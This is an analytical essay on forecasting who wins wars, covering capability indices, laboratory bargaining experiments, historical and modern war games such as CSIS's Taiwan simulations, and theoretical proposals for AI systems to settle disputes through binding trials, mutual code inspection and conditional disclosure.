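A's capability ratio is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, so A counts as the stronger state, although B spends three times as much on its forces and makes five times as much steel.

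Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested this ratio on militarised disputes, which are clashes where one government deliberately threatens, displays or uses force against another (definition quoted in *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal*, 2025). The ratio predicted how disputes would end barely better than random guessing. They then fed the six components separately into a combination of machine-learning models, which learned from past disputes how much weight to give each. The resulting score estimates the chance that A would win a fight against B, and it predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the ratio.

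The new measure improves on guessing about ten times as much as the ratio does, but that improvement can still be small. If guessing scored 0, perfect forecasting scored 100 and the ratio scored 1, the new measure would score about 10. Most militarised disputes also end in stalemate, and many involve only threats, so a measure that forecasts disputes well may not forecast wars well.

*The Poverty of Statistics* (Ludvík 2015) examines nine wars between great powers over about 160 years. The side that spent more on its military before the war won six of them, and the side with the larger peacetime army won four. Nine tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads about a quarter of the time, so even spending's better record as a predictor could easily be luck.

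Battles are more numerous than wars, but material resources predict their winners no better. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports a study by the political scientist Michael Beckley of 381 battles since 1900. Earlier research had found that material resources predicted the victor no better than a coin toss, and Beckley found that the best single predictor was income per head. A rival could look that up, too, without a trial of strength, but it is a rough sign of how well an army trains and organises itself, which a trial could measure more directly.

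### How armies fight

The political scientist Stephen Biddle gives a reason for these poor forecasts in his book *Military Power* (2004). He argues that how an army uses its soldiers and weapons has become increasingly important since 1900, because modern firepower destroys troops who expose themselves. Armies survive it by using cover, spreading out, moving in small units while their own fire keeps the enemy under cover, and holding reserves behind a deep defence. According to a review of the book, *Military Power* (2005), Biddle claims that how an army uses its forces matters as much as their size and the quality of their technology.

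Biddle tested the theory with statistics on past wars, case studies and simulated battles. In two of his cases, numerical advantage was a poor guide to the outcome. In March 1918 the Germans had only a slight overall advantage in numbers on the Western Front, yet they broke through British lines that had held for years. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but a deep German defence stopped them.

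If Biddle is right, rivals could learn much more from a trial of strength than from budgets, provided it tested troops fighting as they would in war. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article on the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine, adds influences on the outcome that an exercise between two units would miss, including the ability to send forces far from home and the limits that geography and other states impose.

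Visible strength also predicts the winners of past wars poorly partly because of which disputes become wars. Suppose that 100 pairs of states quarrel. In 80 lopsided pairs, the richer side would win a war 90 per cent of the time, and in the other 20, which are nearly even, it would win 55 per cent of the time. If every pair fought, the richer side would win 72 + 11 = 83 wars on average. But the weaker side in a lopsided pair usually gives way. If only 5 of the lopsided pairs fight, along with all 20 of the even ones, the richer side wins 4.5 + 11 = 15.5 of the 25 wars on average, or 62 per cent. Visible strength may therefore predict outcomes fairly well across all quarrels but badly in those that become wars. The 62 per cent figure matters more for trials of strength, because rivals who can already see who would win do not need a trial.

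### What governments foresaw

A government that starts a war has more information about its own army than any database contains, and presumably thinks it will gain by fighting. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states that started wars won more than 70 per cent of them before 1900, but only about a third since 1945. They assume that states start wars planning to win, and conclude that miscalculation has become more common.

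But a government can reasonably start a war that it will probably lose. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs 20, a one-in-three chance of winning makes a fight worth about 33 − 20 = 13. A government that expects less than 13 from waiting does better to fight, even if it has judged the odds correctly. The figures therefore set an upper limit on how often initiators misjudged their chances, and better forecasts would not have prevented every war that the initiator lost.

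The same kind of data bears on Blainey's claim that peace is more likely when one side is clearly stronger. *The Balance of Power and War* uses data for 1816 to 2014 and finds that the stronger a state is relative to its rival, the more likely it is to start a confrontation, but that unequal pairs fight less often than equal ones. Both can be true. For example, if two equal states each started 5 confrontations in a given period, while in an unequal pair the stronger started 6 and the weaker 1, the equal pair would have 10 confrontations and the unequal pair 7. Both effects were so small that knowing the balance of power hardly changed the predicted chance of conflict.

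Carroll and Kenkel found a clearer pattern when they repeated an earlier study with their more accurate score. Conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement had a preponderance of power. This follows from Fearon's reasoning. A state that expects 60 from a war over a prize of 100 has no reason to fight if it already holds 70, but if it holds 30, it will fight unless its rival gives way. A trial that confirmed such a state's strength would help prevent war only if the rival then offered it more.

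### Do battles teach rivals enough to settle?

Once a war begins, both governments see results that neither can dismiss as boasting. If wars start because rivals disagree about their strength, a run of clear results should end them sooner than a mix of victories and defeats, as in models of learning by fighting. Kristopher Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, and Alex Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, tested ideas of this kind on wars between states. Researchers use studies like these to follow each war over time and test whether battlefield results so far make the war more likely to end in the next period.

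The two studies measure battlefield events differently. Ramsay used records of individual battles, which can show who won each one and with what losses. These records depend on how historians divide the fighting into battles and decide who won, and critics have found serious errors in the most widely used battle dataset. Weisiger compiled figures on when each side's soldiers died. These figures can cover long periods of fighting without a named battle, but they do not show who was winning, since an army can lose more men than its enemy and still take the ground.

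Weisiger's results broadly support the idea that governments learn from fighting. Wars were more likely to end after heavier fighting, and governments whose armies had done badly were more willing to make concessions. Counting victories instead of deaths could lead to a different conclusion about the same war. On the Western Front between 1915 and 1917, for example, the armies lost enormous numbers of men while the front hardly moved. A researcher who measured information by deaths would conclude that both sides had received a great deal of it, but one who counted victories and defeats would find little difference between them.

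Neither kind of data can separate the effect of what an army learns in battle from the effect of its losses. Suppose two armies of 100,000 meet, and A loses 30,000 men while B loses 10,000. A has learned that its soldiers are less effective than it thought. It also now has 70,000 men against 90,000, and under Lanchester's square law this difference in numbers alone would make it only about 60 per cent as strong as B. If A then asks for terms, the reason could be either what it learned or the men it lost. A trial of strength can provide only the information, so evidence that wars end after heavy fighting may overstate what a trial would achieve.

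A government may also keep fighting after it learns that it is losing. Dan Reiter, in *How Wars End* (2009), argues that states often do so because they do not trust the enemy to keep a settlement. In one of his cases, Britain in 1940, France had fallen and the British army had left its heavy equipment at Dunkirk, so the government had good reason to think its chances were worse. But Hitler had broken earlier agreements, and the government could not rely on him to keep a new one.

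### Quek's experiments and the problem of shifting power

Historians can rarely tell whether a particular war came from private information or from a lack of trust in promises, because most wars involved both. In a laboratory, a researcher can include one without the other. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Kai Quek, 2017) tested Fearon's explanations this way, on people playing bargaining games for money. Players fought much more often when they could not commit themselves to a future division of the prize. When power was shifting between them, adding private information made no significant difference.

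A two-year example shows why a shift in power leads to war. Suppose a prize yields 100 each year, and the winner of a war keeps it for both years. War costs each side 20. Side A would win 70 per cent of the time this year but only 20 per cent next year.

- If A fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120.
- If A keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year a fight would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to it, so B will have no reason to give it anything.

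A therefore attacks, even if B offers it everything this year. B expects only 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 from the war, so both would prefer an agreement that gave A 65 and B 35 each year. But A cannot trust B to hand over the second 65.

The example also suggests why private information might matter little in such a game. A attacks whenever its chance of winning this year is above 60 per cent. If B does not know whether the figure is 65 or 75 per cent, learning it changes nothing, because A attacks either way. Private information could still matter when power is stable, since the models in earlier sections make it the main cause of war in that case. It may also have an effect too small for one experiment to detect.

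In Dustin Tingley's experiment, reported in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), players repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. They failed to agree more often when the game was more likely to continue, because a player who was losing strength had more future rounds to worry about. In such cases a trial of strength could confirm that A is stronger today, but B already knows that, and the players would still need someone to guarantee the later payments.

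### Tossing a coin instead of fighting

*When Parity Promotes Peace*, by Erik Kimbrough, Roman Sheremeta and Timothy Shields (2014), reports an experiment in which players had a choice that resembles a very cheap binding trial. Two players competed for an indivisible prize, and before the contest they could agree to toss a fair coin for it. The toss doesn't show who would win the contest, so the experiment tests only when people will accept a cheap decision in place of a fight.

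A contest of the kind that Leeson used for trial by battle shows what the players should do. Let x and y be the amounts the two players spend, and a and b how effective their spending is. The first player wins with probability

ax/(ax + by)

At equilibrium both spend the same amount. If s = a/(a + b) is the first player's chance of winning and V the prize, each spends Vs(1 − s), so the contest is worth

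Vs − Vs(1 − s) = Vs²

to the first player. A coin toss is worth V/2. The stronger player should therefore accept the coin only if s² is below one half, which means a chance of winning below 71 per cent, or spending that is less than 2.4 times as effective as the other player's. The table shows the result for a prize of 100, where the coin is worth 50 to each.

| Stronger player's advantage | Its chance of winning | Each spends | Value of fighting to the stronger | Value of fighting to the weaker | Stronger accepts a coin toss |
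|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Twice as effective | 67% | 22 | 44 | 11 | Yes |
| Four times as effective | 80% | 16 | 64 | 4 | No |

In the experiment, the coin prevented only some of the fights between players of similar strength, whereas the theory predicted it would prevent all of them. It also reduced fighting between very unequal players, even though the stronger player should have refused the coin. Some people apparently value a fair procedure, or dislike fighting, enough to give up part of what their strength would bring them.

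A fair coin is a poor substitute for a fight between unequal players because it ignores strength, so a weighted lottery would do better. In the last row of the table, any lottery that gave the stronger player between a 64 and 96 per cent chance of winning would make both better off than fighting. But players can choose such odds only if they roughly agree how strong each of them is. The players in the experiment already knew this, but in real disputes a trial of strength could help them agree.

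### Whether the loser keeps its word

An evenly matched player who lost the toss could still expect to gain about 25 by fighting. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta, Shields and Jared Rubin (2015) let players ignore the result of such a procedure, but many kept to it anyway.

The experimenters also varied whether joining the procedure was free, cost money, or was compulsory. Losers broke the agreement more often when joining was free or compulsory than when players had paid to join. The fee may screen out people who don't mean to comply, or it may make players take the agreement more seriously. But it also put some groups off joining, and overall there was more fighting when joining cost money than when it did not. A fee for entering a trial of strength could therefore make losers more likely to comply with the result and still leave more disputes unsettled.

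Kimbrough and Sheremeta found similarly mixed results in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013). One player could offer the other money to give up the contest. In theory, an equally matched responder should accept any offer above 25, the expected value of fighting, which leaves almost 75 for the proposer. When accepted offers were binding, they reduced fighting, but proposers offered more than the theory predicts and responders still rejected 30 per cent of offers. Non-binding offers, which in theory should have no effect, also prevented some of the waste, but less than binding offers did.

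People may also be slow to infer weakness from a refusal to be tested. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin let one player see a number and either show it to another player or keep quiet. By the unravelling argument, almost everyone should show the number. Players with good numbers did, but those with poor ones often did not. The other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly received feedback on their guesses. A weak side could therefore refuse a trial and suffer less for it than the theory implies, at least against an inexperienced opponent.

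### Students playing for small sums

The players in these games are usually students, who can win or lose a few dollars. Researchers assign them at random to different rules, so a difference in behaviour between the groups shows the effect of the rules. Researchers cannot do this with historical wars. Quek's finding about commitment is therefore good evidence that the inability to make promises can cause people to fight, even when they have nothing against each other.

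The amount of fighting in a laboratory is a much worse guide to how much governments would fight. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, compared 30 experiments and found that players spent a median of 72 per cent more than the equilibrium amount. In an even contest for a prize of 100, that means 43 each instead of 25, which cuts the average gain from fighting from 25 to 7. Players may overspend because they enjoy winning or misjudge the odds. Governments could overspend too, but they have advisers, time to think and far more to lose, and nobody knows whether these would reduce the excess.

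The experimenters also tell the players the rules and the chances of winning, and they pay out the prize, so nobody can argue, as real rivals might, that a contest measured the wrong thing or that the other side hid its strength. A player who decides to fight bears the losses, whereas a leader's soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the losses of a war. Students who honour a lost coin toss show that people sometimes keep an agreement they could profitably break, but they give up only a few dollars. A leader who gave up a province after losing a toss might also lose office.

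## War games as forecasts of real wars

Unlike players in a laboratory, military staffs have to estimate their chances of winning a fight. One way is to hold a war game, a simulated war that people or computers play under set rules. Nobody dies in a war game, and even the largest costs far less than a battle. If war games reliably predicted who would win real wars, two governments could play one and settle their dispute based on the result.

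### How a game turns moves into losses

A war game starts with a scenario that lists each side's forces, the date the war begins and what the players may do. The players decide where to move and what to attack. Umpires, dice or a computer model then determine what each attack destroys, and the players respond in the next turn.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published an unusually detailed account of one war game. Cancian and Heginbotham's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) describes a simulated Chinese invasion of Taiwan that their team ran 24 times. According to Military Times' *In think tank’s Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*, the players were retired officers, officials and think-tank experts, and separate maps showed the American and Chinese views of the war. Each turn stood for half a week, and most runs lasted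 about six turns.

An attack on American warships by supersonic missiles shows how the rules work. From the 1991 Gulf War, CSIS estimated that 15 per cent of missiles would fail at launch or soon after. The ships fire two interceptors at each of the others. An interceptor hits 70 per cent of the time, so both miss with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Ten per cent of the missiles that get through go astray, and jamming and last-ditch defences stop 70 per cent of the rest. The share of missiles that hit a ship is therefore

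0.85 × 0.09 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.02

or about half a hit from a salvo of 25. The team then added a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic mistake by the attackers and the same for the defenders, and made a table for a 20-sided die.

| Die roll | Chance | Result of one salvo |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 30% | No hits |
| 7–13 | 35% | 1 hit |
| 14–17 | 20% | 2 hits |
| 18–19 | 10% | 3 hits |
| 20 | 5% | All the ships destroyed |

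In the team's demonstration, 24 bombers fire four salvoes at three ships. The dice show 13, 3, 15 and 2, which give 1, 0, 2 and 0 hits. Each ship takes one hit and is out of the fight. The chance of all four salvoes missing is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent.

Game designers can build rules like this from the performance of individual weapons, or they can take rates directly from past wars. The CSIS team based its estimate of how fast China could unload its troops on American landings late in the Second World War, including Normandy and Okinawa. Some Cold War computer models calculated ground losses from Lanchester's laws, which fit the records of real battles poorly.

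The result can depend heavily on a single estimate. If each interceptor worked 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, both would miss 36 per cent of the time instead of 9, and four times as many missiles would get past them. Tests are an unreliable guide to such figures. Before the Vietnam War, tests suggested that two American air-to-air missiles would hit 71 and 65 per cent of the time, but in combat they hit 9 and 15 per cent of the time. CSIS also cites a study of attacks on warships since 1967, in which 34 of 124 missiles fired at alert, defended ships (27 per cent) hit their targets. Under the game's standard rules, the rate for supersonic missiles is about 7 per cent.

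### The rehearsal for Midway

The best-known story about war games concerns Japan's rehearsal of its attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Japanese commanders met for the rehearsal aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May 1942. The player controlling the American forces sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese aircraft carriers. The umpire rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the number to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* stayed sunk at first but reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. A month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and two other carriers in the real battle.

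The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the US Navy's own account, presents Japan's war game before the battle as a warning that the Japanese ignored. In this version, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what their commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, would later do, and an umpire ruled it impossible. Rob Doane, a museum curator, is more sceptical in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). No records of the game survive, and the story of the umpire's ruling rests on one witness, the pilot Mitsuo Fuchida. He published it in 1951 for Japanese readers who were critical of their wartime leaders, and historians have since shown that other parts of his account of the war were false.

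Even if Fuchida told the truth, the umpire's ruling was a bad forecast of how the carriers would be lost. Land-based bombers sank them in the game, but in the battle B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers and hit nothing, because bombs dropped from high altitude rarely hit a ship manoeuvring at speed. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. Doane therefore thinks Ugaki was right to overturn the result. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, whom he quotes, still call the game "four days of scripted silliness", since its organisers seem to have treated it as a formality.

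A better-documented case is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, used cruise missiles and swarms of small boats to sink sixteen American warships in the simulation. Ending the exercise there would have left the other participants with nothing to do, so the organisers put the ships back into play. They later restricted what Van Riper could do. When one side employs the umpires, it may overturn a result it dislikes.

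### American games about a war with Japan

Between the world wars, American naval officers at the Naval War College in Rhode Island played well over a hundred games against an imaginary Japanese fleet. According to CSIS, the college based the chances of hitting a ship on real tests of bombers and naval guns. Nimitz said after the war that officers had played it out in so many ways that nothing surprised them except the kamikaze attacks.

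The navy seems to have learned useful lessons from the games. An early plan was to send the fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. Players found that damaged ships would have nowhere to go for repairs, and by the mid-1930s planners preferred to advance step by step and seize island bases on the way, which is broadly what the Americans did in the war. In the games, carriers also did better the more aircraft they could get into the air at once. Captain Joseph Reeves took this idea from the college to the navy's first carrier, *Langley*, and roughly tripled the number of aircraft it operated.

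Nimitz's remark is weaker evidence that games can forecast a war than it sounds. Suppose that officers play a hundred games, ten for each of ten ways a war might go. Whichever of these happens, ten games will have resembled it and nobody will be surprised, but the games will not have shown which to expect. They also could not include what the designers did not know. American officers went to war unaware of how far Japan's oxygen-fuelled torpedoes could travel, and the torpedoes sank several American cruisers in 1942 and 1943.

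### Casualties in the Gulf

Before the Gulf War of 1991, several analysts forecast American losses using mathematical models of how ground forces wear each other down. Many war games use similar models to decide losses. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, for example, expected between about 3,000 and 16,000 American casualties, including at least 1,000 deaths. About 150 Americans died in battle, so his lowest figure for deaths was about seven times too high.

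Epstein correctly predicted that the American side would win, but rivals also consider likely losses when deciding what settlement to accept. According to the Iraqi transcript of a July 1990 meeting, Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. A war game with losses like those forecast might have strengthened his belief that the Americans would not fight for Kuwait.

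Stephen Biddle later argued that the models did not account for how American technology interacted with Iraqi mistakes. Many Iraqi units had dug poor positions and posted no effective sentries, and American tanks could see and hit them from beyond the range at which the Iraqis could return fire. When Biddle re-ran one of the battles on a computer, American losses rose sharply if he removed either the technology or the mistakes. Analysts knew about the technology before the war, but they could hardly have known how poorly the Iraqis would dig their positions.

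### The Baltic states and Ukraine

Between summer 2014 and spring 2015, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, ran war games simulating a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. Shlapak and Johnson (2016), in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*, report that Russian forces never took longer than 60 hours to reach the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga, the Estonian and Latvian capitals. The shortest time was 36 hours, according to *Small Wars Journal* (2016). The researchers thought about seven NATO brigades, three of them heavily armoured and all in place when the war began, might prevent this. The analyst Michael Kofman criticised the report at length, and Shlapak and Johnson replied in RAND's *In Defense of a Wargame* (2016).

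Nobody can check this forecast, because Russia has not invaded the Baltic states. In 2017 NATO stationed a battalion-sized force in each of them and in Poland. These forces were far smaller than seven brigades but may have helped to deter an attack. When a war game leads a government to prepare, the preparation can prevent the war that would have tested the forecast.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested what people believed about the Russian army. The Kremlin and Western analysts both expected Kyiv to fall within days, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Nine Things Western Analysts Got Wrong About Russia*. Russian troops instead withdrew from around the city after about five weeks, and the war went on for years. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien wrote that experts' judgments of the two armies had been "wildly at variance with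 reality" and held with remarkable certainty. Cohen and O'Brien blame misplaced faith in Russia's military modernisation and control of the air, and underestimation of Ukrainian resilience. *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?*, a 2024 reply in The National Interest, argues that wars are inherently hard to predict.

Most of these forecasts were expert opinions, not game results. But the designer of a game in 2021 would have consulted the same experts about how well each army would fight, and the game would probably have ended in a quick Russian victory. Russian and Western umpires could have agreed on its rules and still been wrong. If the game had settled the dispute, Ukraine's government, which chose to resist, would have had to accept a result that the war then contradicted. The wrong forecast also affected the war. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Western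 governments at first sent only light weapons because many people thought it pointless to give heavy ones to a country about to lose.

### The same invasion under different assumptions

The CSIS team says its Taiwan game does not predict the future. Running it repeatedly under different assumptions let the researchers see which ones changed the outcome. The table shows averages. The report gives both 18 and 19 as the number of runs with assumptions that favoured China.

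| Assumptions | Runs | Share of Taiwan that China held at the end | American combat aircraft lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, which the team thought most likely | 3 | 7% | 270 | Two clear Chinese defeats, one stalemate |
| Favourable to China | 18 or 19 | 17% | 484 | Three clear Chinese defeats, the rest mostly stalemates |
| Favourable to Taiwan | 2 | 2% | 200 | Two clear Chinese defeats |
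| Taiwan fights without help | 1 | All | 0 | Chinese victory in ten weeks |

All the runs favourable to China assumed that the American JASSM-ER missile could not hit moving ships. The United States has thousands of these missiles, which bombers can launch from far away, but it is uncertain how well they can hit such targets. In the base case they could, and the Chinese landing fleet was soon sunk. When the team assumed that they could not, the Americans had to rely on a different missile, of which they had only about 450, and the fighting lasted longer. The team also looked for conditions under which China would win despite American intervention, and found them in a scenario in which Japan stayed neutral and the Chinese put the American bombers out of action.

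The players' decisions also affected the results. In the runs favourable to China, American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774, mainly because some teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan, where missiles destroyed them on the ground, while others were more cautious. A single run could therefore give a very misleading picture of a typical war.

Playing a war game more times reduces the effect of luck but cannot correct a mistaken rule. Suppose that China would win a real war 40 per cent of the time, but an error in the missile tables makes it win 80 per cent of the games. If the rivals play 25 games and accept the majority result, the chance that they wrongly pick China as the likely winner is more than 99.9 per cent, compared with 80 per cent after a single game. Language models that played both sides could repeat a game thousands of times, but the same error would affect every run.

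Experts on the same side can also disagree about the rules. Accounts of the Pentagon's classified games suggest that the United States usually does badly in them. Air Force general Clinton Hinote said in 2021 that his service had been losing its games faster and faster. CSIS offers several possible reasons why these results differ from its own. Classified games rely more on data about individual weapons, which may make a landing look quicker than past landings have been. Their designers often choose especially difficult cases, or set the war up to 20 years in the future. Many of the results that become public also support programmes that the agency running the game wants. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the games' assumptions are secret.

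### Playing against the real enemy

In all these games, one country's officers and experts played both sides. Two hostile governments would first have to agree on the rules for calculating losses, and they often disagree about exactly those rules. Suppose A believes its interceptors hit 70 per cent of the time, and B believes they hit 40 per cent. If the other estimates in the missile example stay the same, a salvo of 25 missiles scores on average about half a hit under A's figure and about two hits under B's. If the war depends on whether A's ships survive, A may win the game under its own rule and lose it under B's, and neither result would change anyone's mind. A compromise figure of 55 per cent would give about 1.2 hits, but neither side would believe the figure behind that result.

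The rivals could fire the interceptors at test missiles and use the result. This would be a real trial of strength for one weapon, but it would show B what the interceptors can and cannot do. The interceptors might also do much worse in combat than in tests, as the missiles used in Vietnam did. Some of the most important quantities, such as the competence of each side's forces, cannot be tested this way. The CSIS team assumed in its base case that American, Chinese and Taiwanese forces were equally competent, because differences in competence are often unclear before a war. The experts' worst errors about Ukraine concerned these differences.

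For a joint game to forecast a real war, each side would also have to play its real plan. General John Hyten, then the second most senior American officer, said that in one classified game the American side lost its networks almost at once. If China used such a cyberattack in a joint game, it would show the Americans which networks to repair. China hid its troops in Korea to avoid giving the Americans a similar warning.

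If both sides hold something back from a joint war game, each will discount a bad result. In the first section's example, the rivals could settle only if their estimates of their own chances added up to no more than 1.4. Suppose the game suggests A would win 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, but each believes its secret plan would add 25 percentage points. A's estimate is then 0.85 and B's is 0.65, which add up to 1.5, so the rivals fight even though both accept the game as a fair test of everything they put into it.

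Even a game with agreed rules might not produce a clear loser. Most of the CSIS runs that favoured China ended in stalemate, so the team had to judge which side the trend favoured. The Spartans and Argives went to battle at Thyrea because they disagreed on a similar judgment. Major Jesse Humpal describes a Taiwan game in which the American players on each side concluded afterwards that they had shown restraint and the other side had been provocative, even though they had no province at stake. A government that lost a province in a game could blame its player's tactics, and its army would still be intact.

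A joint game could still serve as an informative trial by showing the rivals which of their disagreements matter. In the CSIS base case, about 90 per cent of American, Japanese and Taiwanese aircraft losses were on the ground. In one run, the team assumed that American pilots and the newest American fighters were superior, and this made little difference. Two governments that each believed their own pilots were better could learn from such a game that the difference in skill would hardly affect who won, and neither would have to admit that it was wrong. The lesson would apply only to the war they had simulated. China might blockade Taiwan instead of invading it, and CSIS studied a blockade in a separate game that it ran 26 times, according to its *Report Launch*.

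Hostile governments have sometimes played war games together. The *Guardian* reported in 2012 that American and Chinese officials had taken part in two war games about cyberattacks the year before, organised by CSIS and a Chinese research institute. In one, each side described how it would react to a sophisticated computer virus. In the second, they described how they would react if they knew that the other side had launched the attack. The games were meant to stop a real incident from escalating, and neither government staked anything on the outcome.

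## Proposals for test contests between AI systems

Two hostile governments could hardly settle a dispute with a war game, because they would argue over its rules and hold back their real plans. Unlike a government, a program can copy itself, let another program read its code, and run on hardware that deletes what it has learned. Several writers have asked whether AI systems could use these abilities to avoid a war. Most of this work is theoretical, and researchers have tested only small parts of it.

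The simplest proposal comes from a 2017 online discussion. One participant suggested that two AI systems about to go to war could agree on another way to find out who would win, such as fighting in 1 per cent of the universe or simulating the war, and commit beforehand to accept the result.

### The argument and its premises

The argument extends the first section's point that rivals who each expect to win a war also expect to win a trial that would have the same winner, so both prefer a binding trial that harms them less than the war. In that section's example, each side suffers losses of 20 in a war over a prize worth 100. If losses shrink in proportion to the size of the war, fighting in 1 per cent of the disputed territory reduces each side's losses to 0.2, so A and B should both choose the trial.

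The argument needs five premises:

- The rivals would fight because they disagree about who would win.
- Both expect the trial to go the same way as the war.
- The trial costs much less than the war and does not spread.
- Each side can bind itself to the result and prove this to the other.
- Neither side ends up worse placed for a war if the agreement fails.

The participant who made the proposal assumed the fourth premise, reasoning that a sufficiently rational agent can commit itself. But an AI system might reason very well and still be unable to prove to a rival that it will keep its word.

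Another participant, drawing on Fearon, doubted that the rivals would agree to the trial. If missing information is serious enough to make them fight rather than bargain, it may also make them fight rather than hold a test. Whether this objection holds depends on why they would fight.

| Why the rivals would fight | What happens to a binding trial |
|---|---|
| They know the same facts but draw different conclusions | Both accept, if they agree on what the trial would prove |
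| The weaker side is bluffing | It refuses an accurate trial, unless refusing would expose it |
| The stronger side is hiding how it would win | It accepts only if it trusts the other side to honour the result |
| Neither side can keep a promise | The loser fights anyway |
| One side is gaining strength faster | The result soon goes out of date |

The third row is the usual case in which a side wants secrecy. Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, but only while B does not know about it. A war is worth 80 − 20 = 60 to A. In a binding trial A would use the weapon, win 80 per cent of the time and collect 100 if B kept its word. If B broke its word, A would have to fight a war in which B knew about the weapon, which is worth only 50 − 20 = 30. If B keeps its word with probability q, the trial is worth 0.8 × (100q + 30(1 − q)) to A. This is more than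 60 only if q is above about 64 per cent, so A's secret is a reason to refuse the trial only if A seriously doubts B's promise.

### Partial wars and simulated wars

A war in 1 per cent of the territory would be a fairer test than a duel between champions, because each side could send 1 per cent of its forces, preserving the ratio between the two sides. But each side would have to prove that it had sent a typical sample and not its best units. Some ways of winning cannot be scaled down. A cyberattack that exploits a flaw in the rival's software either works or fails, and the rival can repair the flaw once it has seen the attack.

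The trial also has to stay small. The losing side still has 99 per cent of its forces in reserve and may be tempted to use them. If one trial in ten spread into a full war, each side's average losses would rise from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.2. That is still far less than the 20 each would lose in a full war, so a partial war could be worth holding even if it sometimes escalated.

A simulated war destroys nothing, but the rivals have to pay for the computing and agree on the model. Agreeing on the model is also a problem for the umpires of real war games. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives three reasons to expect more disagreement when AI is involved: AI capabilities are notoriously hard to measure, a war would involve new kinds of weapons, and the two sides might analyse the same information very differently. The paper is about war between AI systems and humans, but the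 first two reasons apply equally to two AI systems. Whether the third applies depends on how similar the two systems are.

Simulating a rival to learn whether it would fight might cost as much as the war. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), Clifton considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. Clifton suggests that in a complex civilisation run by such systems, the willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that a rival could learn it only by running expensive simulations of what the civilisation would do in many situations. If a simulation costs A and B 30 between them and has a three in four chance of preventing a war that would cost them 40, it saves them nothing on average.

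### Letting a rival inspect a copy

Two AI systems might not need to simulate a whole war if each could inspect the other. Clifton describes a way to do this while limiting what each learns. Each system makes a copy of itself, and the copies inspect each other and report to the originals only what they need to reach a bargain. For example, the copies might report that system A would win 60 per cent of the time without saying why.

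Copying a program takes little effort, but each side has to trust that the copy matches the system that will act. In the 2017 discussion, one participant objected that a rival could fake any source code it handed over. A copy can also reveal a system's plans, its preferences and the promises it has built into itself, but not how many data centres, factories or weapons it controls. Learning that would require a separate inspection.

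Clifton has two further doubts about the early years of such systems. AI systems might become able to start destructive wars before they can understand each other's inner workings, and so be little better than humans at settling disputes. They might also be able to build more transparent versions of themselves, but fall behind their rivals while doing so. Suppose A and B are equally strong, so that fighting now is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to A. If A works on transparency and succeeds, the two share the prize equally and A gets 50. If the work fails, A's chance of winning will have dropped to 0.4, and war will be worth only 20 to it. A should attack now if it thinks the work has less than a one in three chance of success.

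### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, work out what rivals could achieve if each could prove facts about itself and make its promises depend on the other's promises. They start from program equilibrium, an idea Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Tennenholtz let each player send a program that could read the other program's code. If both send a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, neither player gains by sending a different one, because the opponent's program would betray it.

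DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information. Each player first learns something about itself, such as the strength of its army, and then submits a "commitment device". Based on the other players' devices, this device determines which of those players learn its owner's private information and what its owner does. All the devices also receive a random signal that everyone trusts, so the players can agree on a lottery.

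The players aim for a particular outcome, and each submits a device with two rules:

1. If the other player has submitted the agreed device, reveal the private information and carry out the agreed action.
2. If the other player has submitted anything else, tell it nothing and do whatever hurts it most.

The rules refer to which device the other player chose, not to what that device will decide. Otherwise each device would need the other's decision before making its own, and neither would reach an answer.

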